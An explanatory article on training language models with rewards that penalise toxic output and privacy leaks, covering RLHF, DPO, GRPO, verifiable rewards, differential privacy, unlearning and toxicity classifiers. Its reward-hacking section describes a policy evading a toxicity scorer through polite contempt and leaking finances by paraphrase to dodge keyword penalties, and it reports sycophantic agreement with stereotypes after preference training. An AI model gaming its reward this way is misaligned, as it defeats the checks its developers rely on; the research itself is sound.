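# Reward models that penalise privacy leaks and toxic output

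## How a reward model trains a language model

A reward model, usually itself a language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. To train another language model, developers have it write responses, which the reward model scores. A training algorithm then adjusts the model being trained so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model learns from people's judgements about which of several responses is better. Developers can also lower the reward for responses that contain toxic text (rude, hateful or abusive language) or disclose personal data (information that identifies a person or concerns an identifiable person).

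One request is enough to show the difficulty. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, describe an assistant that books a treatment appointment using a user's stored information. Suppose the file holds the patient's name, the treatment she wants and her doctor's referral, all of which the clinic needs, and also her bank balance and a loan reference. The assistant could send the clinic the three items it needs. It could paste in the whole file, in which case the patient gets her appointment and the receptionist learns her bank balance. Or it could decline to handle medical records, and then nothing leaks and nobody has an appointment. A reward for helpfulness alone scores the first two outcomes about equally. A reward for not leaking cannot separate the careful message from the refusal. (The balance is a leak because of who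 receives it: under contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its context, the same figure could properly go to a mortgage lender.)

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The language model in training is usually called the policy, because it acts as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The standard way to train one against human judgements comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one.

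To turn such labels into a score, the researchers took the fine-tuned model, removed its last layer and trained it to output one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts the chance that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

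If the careful message to the clinic scores 1 point higher than the message containing the whole file, the predicted probability that it is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 points gives about 95%.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the human actually chose. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the loss on one pair is

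$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function on the right of the first formula. A gap of 1 in the right direction costs 0.31, a gap of zero costs 0.69, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction costs 1.31. The pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore change it most.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, which is why the InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. This matters for safety because a score learned this way has no natural point below which a response is unacceptable. If both responses in a pair disclose the bank balance, the labeller still has to prefer one, and training still raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

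### Reward minus distance from the starting point

Once the reward model exists, the policy trains against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage of training. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. If training has made a response ten times as probable as before, that logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the objective subtracts 0.23 from the response's reward.

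There are two reasons for the deduction, according to Rafailov and colleagues. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and the KL term keeps the policy in that region. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate, and its effect is steep. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

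$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write the careful message and the whole-file message, and the careful one scores 1 point more. With $\beta = 1$, when the best policy sends one of these two messages, it sends the whole file 27% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds against the leak rise to about 22,000 to 1. A penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward when a response has an unwanted property. Under the formula, no finite penalty reduces the probability of a leak to exactly zero if the starting model could produce it.

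*AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omit the KL term when training models on mathematics, arguing that it hinders exploration. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correct answers, so it has no learned score that becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model. The case for omitting the KL term is weaker for toxicity or privacy, where the score is usually a model's estimate or an imperfect rule.

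### PPO, GRPO and DPO

InstructGPT maximised the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected reward, and the advantage is the actual outcome minus the expected one. Training makes choices with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep a single batch from changing the policy too much, PPO clips the gain from each change. With the typical setting of 0.2, raising a choice's probability by more than 20% over its value before the update brings no further gain. The KL term limits how far the policy moves from its starting point over all the updates.

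The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper's own training), and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four attempts at the clinic message might receive rewards of 1 for the careful version, 0.5 for a version that includes one of the two financial items, 0 for the whole file and 0 for a refusal. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages are about +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9.

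The message that leaks one item gets a positive advantage here because the rest of the group was worse, so this update makes it more probable. Later updates make it less probable only once careful messages are common enough to raise the average reward above 0.5. If all the responses in a group leak equally and are equally helpful, their rewards are the same and the policy learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* handles the equivalent problem in mathematics by keeping only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer.

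Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues solved the closed-form expression above for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the gap between two responses to one prompt, the extra term cancels, and the loss becomes

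$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The change in the probability the policy gives a response serves as the reward. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. This method is simple, but the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs. If it develops a new way of leaking private data during training, the set may contain no example of it.

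### Where safety enters

A developer who wants less toxicity or fewer leaks can change only the **preference labels**. Much then depends on the labellers' instructions. The InstructGPT researchers asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, even when a request was potentially harmful, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. They said that doing otherwise in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) notes that popular open preference datasets are general-purpose and don't explicitly cover properties such as privacy. Even with careful instructions, a labeller can make only one choice per pair. To choose between the whole-file message and the refusal, she must decide whether an appointment is worth a leaked bank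 balance, and the label records her choice but not her reason. Plain DPO allows only this approach, because it has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty.

A developer can instead score harm separately. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked labellers to rank the same two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that complies in full ranks higher for helpfulness, and the one that refuses and mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. They used the harmlessness labels to train a separate cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. An existing classifier can also supply the harm score. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector that Li and colleagues used for measurement, gives any text a score between 0 and 1, which a developer could subtract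 from the reward. A developer must still choose how to balance helpfulness against harm, but separate scores make it possible to change that balance without collecting new labels.

Finally, safety can be a **rule in the reward formula**. This borrows from training on verifiable rewards, which come from a check with a definite answer, such as a unit test for code or a match with the known solution of a mathematics problem. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current edition dates from September 2026, describes how the open Tülu 3 recipe added a short stage of such training after preference tuning and how DeepSeek R1 then scaled it up, with a last stage that mixed verifiable rewards and preference-trained reward models. Lan and colleagues applied the idea to privacy. Each of their training examples lists keywords that the response must contain and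 keywords that it must not, and a program computes

$$R = \frac{\text{required keywords present}}{\text{all required keywords}} - \frac{\text{restricted keywords present}}{\text{all restricted keywords}}$$

with a flat −1 for a response in the wrong format. This formula produces the four rewards in the GRPO example. The careful message to the clinic has three of three required items and none of the two restricted ones, so it earns 1. The refusal contains nothing and earns 0, and the whole-file message earns 1 − 1, also 0. Under equal weights, then, a useless answer and a complete leak are worth the same, and anyone who thinks one of them worse has to change the formula.

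### Reward hacking

Lambert calls a reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and training raises the policy's score on that proxy. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because training makes a kind of response more common if it scores well for the wrong reason and appears often enough in the samples.

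If a reward subtracts the score of a toxicity classifier that responds mainly to abusive words, a policy could lower its measured toxicity without making readers any better off. It could express contempt without using slurs, for example by politely explaining why some group of people does not deserve respect.

A reward model that penalises restricted keywords can miss a privacy leak, as one of Lan and colleagues' training examples can illustrate. A user called Sophia wants to book a restaurant for a private event. Her stored messages include one telling a friend that she has paid off an advance for a loan. The message gives the bank's reference number, which is the restricted keyword. If the assistant tells the restaurant manager that Sophia has just paid off the advance, it discloses her finances but loses no reward, because it hasn't used the keyword. The researchers saw this risk and instructed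 GPT-4, which wrote the examples, to choose keywords that a message could hardly avoid if it used the private information. A reference number meets that requirement only when the number itself is the secret.

The same example can also penalise a reply that leaks nothing. One of its restricted keywords is "private", taken from a chat with the friend, but Sophia uses the phrase "my private event" in her own request. An assistant that repeats her phrase to the restaurant loses reward, and training on enough examples like this would teach it to avoid a harmless word.

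The KL term slows reward hacking by penalising the policy more for making initially rare responses common, but it does this to good responses as well as bad ones. Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. The InstructGPT researchers collected some comparisons on responses from already-trained policies, and *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on the policy's new output mixed with 10% of older data. This helps only if whoever labels the new responses recognises the polite insult or the paraphrased loan as a fault. Retraining does not change a keyword rule, which somebody has to rewrite.

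## What other training objectives leave unaddressed

A reward model trained on people's choices between two answers should give toxic and leaking answers lower scores even without separate penalties, because people usually prefer the answer that insults nobody and doesn't give out a stranger's address. This works only if the preference data contains toxic and leaking answers, annotators recognise them, and the labels keep judgements of harm separate from judgements of helpfulness.

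### Whether ordinary preferences already cover the harm

Most of the experiments in this section use Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset (HH), a public collection of conversations with a preferred and a rejected reply to each. Some of these conversations involve private information. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) reproduces one in which a user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive. In the preferred reply the assistant says the number is not available, and in the rejected reply it gives one. The assistant had already given the man's home address and email address earlier in the conversation, but the label compares only the final replies, so it does not mark that disclosure as a fault.

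A request for a stranger's phone number is an easy case. A harder one is an assistant that writes to a clinic for a patient and has legitimate access to the patient's bank balance. It has to leave the balance out of the message without anyone telling it to. A preference pair can teach this only if someone has written a prompt that includes a stored file and a recipient.

Annotators often disagree about what is toxic. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two datasets in which several people rated each text for hate speech or toxicity, and cites earlier work that found substantial disagreement in both. Preferences do lean the right way on average. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that people more often reject the more toxic answers, but that preferred and rejected answers overlap heavily. Li and colleagues measured the gap in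 HH with the toxicity detector Perspective API. Preferred answers scored 0.13 on average and rejected ones 0.18. Among preferred answers 5.7% scored above 0.5, against 8.6% of rejected ones. Since each pair has one of each, about 40% of the highly toxic answers in the data are answers that an annotator preferred. (Some of these may quote an insult in order to explain it, which a detector can mistake for abuse.)

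Annotators who can recognise a leak may still not base their choice on it. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people judging answers with both strengths and weaknesses decide by whichever aspect is most noticeable. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) says that two-way comparisons also tend to favour assertive answers and flatten differences between people's judgements. A fluent, complete reply with one unnecessary detail about a third person benefits from these tendencies. Sometimes neither option is acceptable. Li and colleagues found an HH pair in which the user asks how to steal an identity. The preferred reply recommends malware, while in the rejected one the assistant asks how the user plans to do it.

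A model may not learn the preferences in its training labels, even when the labels are good. The reward model that Li and colleagues used picked the preferred answer in 69% of pairs it had not seen. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) trained two of Google's small Gemma models with DPO on 500 helpfulness and 500 harmlessness pairs from HH. Afterwards the models gave the more harmless answer the higher probability in only 46% and 44% of test pairs, which is worse than chance. Training lasted just 100 steps, so this is weak evidence about a full-scale run, but it shows that including harmlessness pairs doesn't guarantee that a model will favour harmless answers.

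### Li and colleagues' experiment

In 2024 Li and colleagues tested the argument directly on four small models: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers in about 100,000 HH examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained one copy of each model with PPO and another with DPO, and measured five kinds of behaviour at each stage. The figures below are averages over the four models and both algorithms.

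Toxicity barely changed. The researchers gave each model about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations, sampled five continuations of each and kept the highest toxicity score. Scores rose slightly after SFT and fell slightly after PPO or DPO, and the net change was within the margin of error. The pattern was the same with harmless openings and with system messages that invited rude language. The researchers attribute the rise to SFT copying the preferred answers, including toxic ones, and the fall to the rejected answer in a pair usually being the more toxic of the two.

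Li and colleagues found that privacy leakage rose by 12%, mostly with PPO and DPO. They used 1,800 test prompts, 100 for each of 18 types of personal data, with details drawn from the Enron email archive or generated at random. In the published example, the system message tells the model that phone numbers are private and should not be revealed. The user then lists four people's numbers and asks for one of them. Li and colleagues think that training on comparisons about helpfulness makes a model more willing to comply with the latest request without improving its understanding of why privacy matters.

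In this test, the person who asks for the number has just supplied it, so a model that answers reveals nothing new. The test measures whether the model follows an instruction to keep something secret when a later request conflicts with it. A worse result is only indirect evidence that an assistant might fail to withhold a patient's file from a receptionist.

The largest change was in stereotyping. The models were asked whether they agreed with 1,152 statements, which covered 24 demographic groups and 16 stereotypes in three wordings each. Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%, an average increase of 150%, and SFT caused most of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the explanation is sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever a user claims or seems to want, which people's preference for agreeable answers could reinforce. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure sycophancy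 separately.

Machine ethics was the one clear success. The models read 983 short descriptions of wrongful acts and answered whether each was morally wrong. The share of wrong acts that they failed to condemn fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, an improvement of 31%. (The 31% is a proportion of the starting rate. The 12% for privacy is presumably relative too, in which case a model that leaked in half of the tests would afterwards leak in 56% of them.)

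The ethics result may not show moral progress, because every item described something wrong and the correct answer was always "yes". In the stereotype test, "yes" was always the bad answer. A model that had become more likely to say "yes" would therefore do better on ethics and worse on stereotypes, which is the pattern the researchers found. Including innocent acts in the ethics test would have distinguished this tendency from moral progress.

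Truthfulness, measured as accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions, fell by 25%, and SFT again caused most of the drop. Li and colleagues also found that the models' output became more predictable at nearly every stage. For Llama-7B, perplexity (roughly, how many words the model is choosing among at each step) fell from 6.38 to 5.72 after PPO. They think this concentrates any faults the preference data have already introduced.

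### Tracing the changes to the training data

Li and colleagues then used influence functions to look for the training examples responsible. These functions estimate how a model's loss on a test example would change if training gave one training example slightly more weight. The test examples were pairs of the model's own outputs from before and after a training step. A high contribution score therefore means that a training example pushed the model in the direction its behaviour actually moved. PPO does not learn from the pairs directly, so for PPO they computed the scores on the reward model. Each score lies between −1 and 1, and they averaged the scores over the whole dataset.

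For the two larger models, the averages match the behaviour. The privacy scores for SFT, PPO and DPO are 0.040, 0.088 and 0.124 in Pythia-6.9B, and 0.042, 0.060 and 0.074 in Llama-7B. SFT has the highest stereotype score in both models, at 0.064 and 0.115 respectively. The match is weaker for the smaller models. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, DPO has a slightly lower privacy score than SFT. In some cases where the average is near zero, a handful of examples drove most of the change.

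Li and colleagues treat this match as a cross-check on the method, but it is a weak one because the outputs whose change they wanted to explain were also the test examples. They propose deleting the most harmful pairs from the data. A convincing test would be to do this, retrain the model and measure leakage again, but they report no such run.

They expected larger models to behave similarly because earlier research had not found them inherently more trustworthy. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment on models from 2025 or 2026.

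*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check on the stereotype result. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on HH with three preference methods, including DPO. They showed the model tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, and compared the probabilities it assigned to various personality traits for the speaker. These covert associations kept the same overall pattern under all three methods. Using Mistral 7B or other preference data, including the dataset built for *Safe RLHF*, made no real difference. Associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more, though there are few such names and the measurements are noisy.

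This can't confirm the 150% rise, because agreeing with a stated stereotype is a different behaviour from associating a dialect with a trait. It does show that preference data with explicit safety labels can leave a kind of prejudice almost unchanged. Barnhart and colleagues also found that DPO changed trait associations less when SFT came first, with an average shift of 0.053 compared with 0.175 without SFT.

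### Verifiable rewards for mathematics and code

A verifiable reward scores only the correctness of whatever the check covers. If two solutions to an equation reach the right answer and one of them also insults the user, both earn 1. Training could therefore make insults more or less common as a side effect without affecting the reward. If developers keep a KL term, it would limit such changes.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, looked for such side effects in 15 open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with ordinary instruction-tuned models. Several of their tests come from DecodingTrust, the suite on which Li and colleagues based theirs, which makes the audit the nearest thing to a follow-up on newer models. For the three models trained by GRPO-style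 reinforcement learning, it found:

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | After GRPO-style training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 31.4% |
| Toxicity score, instructions forbidding toxic text | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Stereotyped responses, instructions encouraging bias without naming a group | 1.8% | 11.2% |

A model trained on code showed a comparable rise in toxicity, so mathematics is not the cause. However, other developers released these models, so a difference between two of them reflects everything their developers did differently, not only the reward. The group also has only three models, so one unusual training recipe could change the average substantially.

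Kini and colleagues suspect that the change in toxicity comes from general drift away from the instruction-tuned model, measured by KL divergence. Their results only partly support this. On neutral toxicity prompts, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model had drifted slightly further than the GRPO-trained model of the same size (357 against 346). Yet models trained by such imitation had an average toxicity score of 20.3%, far closer to the starting level than the GRPO-trained models. The direction of drift evidently matters more than the amount, and a reward for correct answers does not control whether a model drifts towards toxicity.

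The most telling privacy result concerns models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, without any reward. Each prompt contained personal data about five people, followed by a direct request for one item. When the prompt began with three examples of refusing such requests, the instruction-tuned models leaked 22% of the time. When it began with three examples of complying, they leaked 97% of the time. The fine-tuned models leaked 83% and 88% of the time, so the examples had largely stopped affecting them. Models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model leaked only 5% of the time after examples of refusal. Training for reasoning can evidently help or harm privacy, and a developer who measures only mathematics scores won't know which has happened.

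### Differentially private reward learning

Preference data can themselves be sensitive. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who describes his early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. Someone with access to the trained model might work out that his conversation was in the training data. Yang and colleagues tried this kind of attack on the Gemma 2 2B model they had trained with DPO on ordinary HH pairs. The attack scored each pair by how likely it was to have been used in training. A pair that had been used scored higher than one that had not about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

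Differential privacy limits what such an attacker can learn. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $E$,

$$P(M(D) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in E) + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding the engineer's conversation can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.65. What this guarantee protects depends on what counts as a record. Many earlier methods protect only the label, so they hide which answer an annotator preferred but not the diagnosis in the prompt. Cho and Sun protect the prompt, both answers and the label together.

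The usual way to get the guarantee is to clip each example's effect on an update and then add random noise large enough to mask any single example. Cho and Sun do this only while training the reward model. They keep the underlying language model fixed and train a single linear layer on its internal representation $\phi$ of each answer. The gradient from one preference pair is then

$$\alpha\,\big(\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

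If no representation is longer than $L$, no pair can contribute more than $2L$, and this bound determines the amount of noise. Training the policy privately is harder because the gradient of DPO divides by the probability of a response. That probability can be close to zero, so a single example can have an enormous effect and clipping distorts the training. Cho and Sun avoid the problem by not training the policy. The original model writes several answers to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest private reward. This step does not use the preference data, so the privacy guarantee still holds.

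The price is accuracy. With 32,000 HH pairs for training, the private reward model picked the preferred answer in 58.9% of test pairs at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Policies trained privately by other methods managed 52% to 53%, though Cho and Sun had to score them differently, by the probability that the policy gave each answer. For a rough comparison, the larger, non-private reward model in Li and colleagues' study reached 69%. More data should help. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the theoretical shortfall from the best policy is

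$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

for $n$ pairs and $d$ features. Doubling the data halves the ordinary statistical error and divides the cost of privacy by four.

None of this protects the people the model writes about. Cho and Sun ran their system on the conversation about the chief executive's phone number. The system returned a phone number when the original model wrote two or four candidate answers, and a refusal when there were eight or more. The phone numbers were invented by the model, which had no real one in its prompt. The differential privacy guarantee held equally in every case, because it concerns the influence of records in the preference data. It does not cover the original model's training data, and it weakens for somebody whose details recur across many records. If ten records concern the same person and $\delta = 0$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{10\varepsilon}$.

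### Deduplication and unlearning

A model can also reveal personal data that it memorised from its training text. Yang and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that memorisation increases with repetition, model size and the amount of context in the prompt. Deduplication, which removes repeated copies from the text before training, addresses only repetition. A model may still memorise a rare sequence that it saw only once. Deduplication that looks for identical passages will also miss a phone number that occurs on ten differently worded pages.

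Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if certain data had never been in its training set. The exact method is to retrain the model without those data, which takes a lot of compute if the model is large. Methods that take less compute adjust the existing model, for instance by lowering the probability of the text in question.

Yang and colleagues' main experiment is similar. They invented 100 identifiers and built preference pairs in which the rejected answer disclosed one of them and the preferred answer did not. They mixed different amounts of these pairs into the HH data and trained with DPO. Then they showed the model the first part of each identifier and measured the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the rest. For Gemma 2 2B, this fell from −7.3 without privacy pairs to −11.8 with the smallest amount and −31.9 with the largest. The corresponding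 probability per token fell from about 1 in 1,500 to far below one in a trillion. Accuracy on helpfulness pairs stayed about the same. Accuracy on harmlessness pairs declined steadily with more privacy pairs in the smaller Gemma model, but not in the larger one.

The model trained without privacy pairs had never been trained on the identifiers, so the large fall does not show whether training with these pairs could remove something a model had memorised. The other models were trained not to produce 100 particular strings, and the researchers tested them on the same 100, so it is also unknown whether the training would protect other identifiers. The researchers do not claim that the method resists a determined attempt at extraction.

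Deduplication and unlearning do not prevent a model from disclosing private information in its context, because they target information in the training data. For example, an assistant might read a patient's bank balance in her file and disclose it minutes later in a message to her clinic, even though the balance was never in its training data.

### Output filters

An output filter checks each response before it reaches anyone, using fixed patterns or a guard model (a classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe). It needs no retraining and works on both memorised and newly supplied data. If a policy leaks in 10% of its responses and the filter misses one leak in twenty, 0.5% of responses still leak. That would be a large gain for little effort if the misses were random, but they usually aren't, because paraphrased disclosures are consistently harder to detect than card numbers.

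A filter also doesn't change the policy. If training has made toxic answers twice as common, the filter has twice as many to catch, and the user doesn't get the answers it blocks. Asking the model to try again helps only if it can produce a better answer, which may be why Cho and Sun's system returned a phone number when it had few candidates to choose from.

Disclosure from context is difficult for a filter too. A pattern that matches bank balances would block the message to the clinic, but also a proper message to a mortgage lender. Telling them apart depends on who will receive the message and what the user wanted done, so the filter would need much the same judgement as the assistant.

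### What a reward for low toxicity and low leakage would miss

A reward with penalties for toxicity and leakage acts on the policy itself and can cover disclosure from context if the training prompts include such cases, but it also has gaps. Suppose a user says that some group of people is lazy and asks whether the model agrees, and the model answers "Yes". The answer contains no abusive words or personal data, so both penalties are zero. If the helpfulness part of the reward reflects the preferences of people who like being agreed with, "Yes" may even score higher than a polite correction. A false medical statement can also avoid both penalties. An invented phone number is penalised as a leak if the scorer matches anything in the format of a phone number, but not if it matches only numbers on a list.

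The table compares the methods on six harms. "Not targeted" means nothing in the method acts on the harm, though the harm may still rise or fall as a side effect.

| Method | Toxic wording | Memorised data | Disclosure from context | Stereotyping | Sycophancy | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | Little net change (Li and colleagues) | Attack could often identify training pairs (Yang and colleagues) | Leakage up 12% (Li and colleagues) | Agreement up 150% (Li and colleagues) | Suspected rise, not measured | Accuracy down 25% (Li and colleagues) |
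| Verifiable rewards | Not targeted; higher in one audit (Kini and colleagues) | Not targeted | Not targeted | Not targeted; higher in one audit (Kini and colleagues) | Not targeted | Reduces wrong answers where a check exists |
| Differentially private reward learning | Not targeted | Limits the influence of each preference record | Not targeted | Not targeted | Not targeted | Not targeted |
| Deduplication and unlearning | Not targeted | Can reduce recall of the text they act on | No effect | Not targeted | Not targeted | Not targeted |
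| Output filters | Block what the classifier detects | Block recognisable formats | Need to know recipient and purpose | Block what the classifier detects | Not targeted | Need a separate fact check |
| Reward penalising only toxicity and leakage | Reduces what the scorer detects | Reduces what the scorer recognises | Reduces it if training includes such cases | Reduces only abusive wording | Not targeted | Not targeted |

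## Toxicity as a training signal

To subtract a penalty for toxic text, a developer needs a toxicity score for each response. For most of the past decade, researchers usually got that score from Perspective API, a free online classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

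### What counts as toxic

Suppose a tenant is quarrelling with her landlord, and an assistant writes her a letter that calls him a worthless parasite. The letter is toxic because it is rude and would end most conversations. If she asks how to break into his email account and the assistant politely explains, the answer is harmful but not toxic, because it insults nobody. The toxicity penalty for that answer will be close to zero, so a developer who wants the model to refuse needs a separate harm score.

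Offensive words can also appear in text that attacks nobody. When the tenant complains to a housing tribunal, she has to quote what the landlord shouted at her. An advertisement for a room in a "queer house share" uses a former insult that many gay people now apply to themselves. Neither text is rude to its readers, so neither is toxic under the definition.

Prejudice in polite wording is harder to classify. The landlord might ask for a courteous note telling his letting agent that families from a certain country neglect their homes and that he would rather not rent to them. The note contains no offensive words, and the agent may see nothing wrong with it, but one of those families would find it insulting and would have good reason to walk away. Whether the note is toxic depends on whose reaction counts, which Jigsaw's definition doesn't specify.

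In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that the definition treats a reader's reaction as a property of the text. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on those feeds, so toxic text does not always drive readers away. The people who labelled Jigsaw's training data followed a looser rule than the published definition. They could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or seemed likely to make someone leave, not necessarily both. A policy trained against the classifier therefore learns indirectly from those labels, not from the published definition.

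### Perspective scores and RealToxicityPrompts

Perspective's scores run from 0 to 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used a version that was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Given a random toxic comment and a random non-toxic one, it scored the toxic one higher 97% of the time.

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API to measure how readily language models produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic, with a score of at least 0.5.

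A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1\le j\le 25} T(y_{ij})$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts and $T(y_{ij})$ is the score of the $j$-th continuation of prompt $i$. A second measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic prompts. Half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

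Both measures describe a model's worst answers and depend heavily on the number of continuations sampled. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one is toxic is 53% with 25 continuations but only 11% with four. Later experiments have used anything from four to 25, so their scores are not comparable. Li and colleagues used five when they found that ordinary preference training barely changed toxicity.

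Perspective is also less reliable on model-generated text, which is what a reward model has to judge. Three of the researchers checked 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 passages by hand. They agreed with Perspective 88% of the time on the web documents and 80% on the GPT-2 passages.

Gehman and colleagues treat a score of 0.7 as a 70% probability that the text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw set the scale on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If 70% of the comments with that score were toxic in the balanced set, only about 11% would be toxic in a stream where 5% of all comments are toxic. For a reward, the ranking of responses matters more than the exact probability. But a developer who sets the size of the penalty as if 0.7 meant "probably toxic" will penalise a lot of harmless text.

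### The closure of Perspective API

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will stay in service until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing the API, and will not directly help users move to a replacement.

Hartmann and colleagues examined the main alternatives to Perspective and found no full replacement. Detoxify is an open classifier trained on datasets that Jigsaw published, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are guard models that take a written policy as input along with the text. This lets developers choose the definition of toxicity, but those who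 word their policies differently will get different scores.

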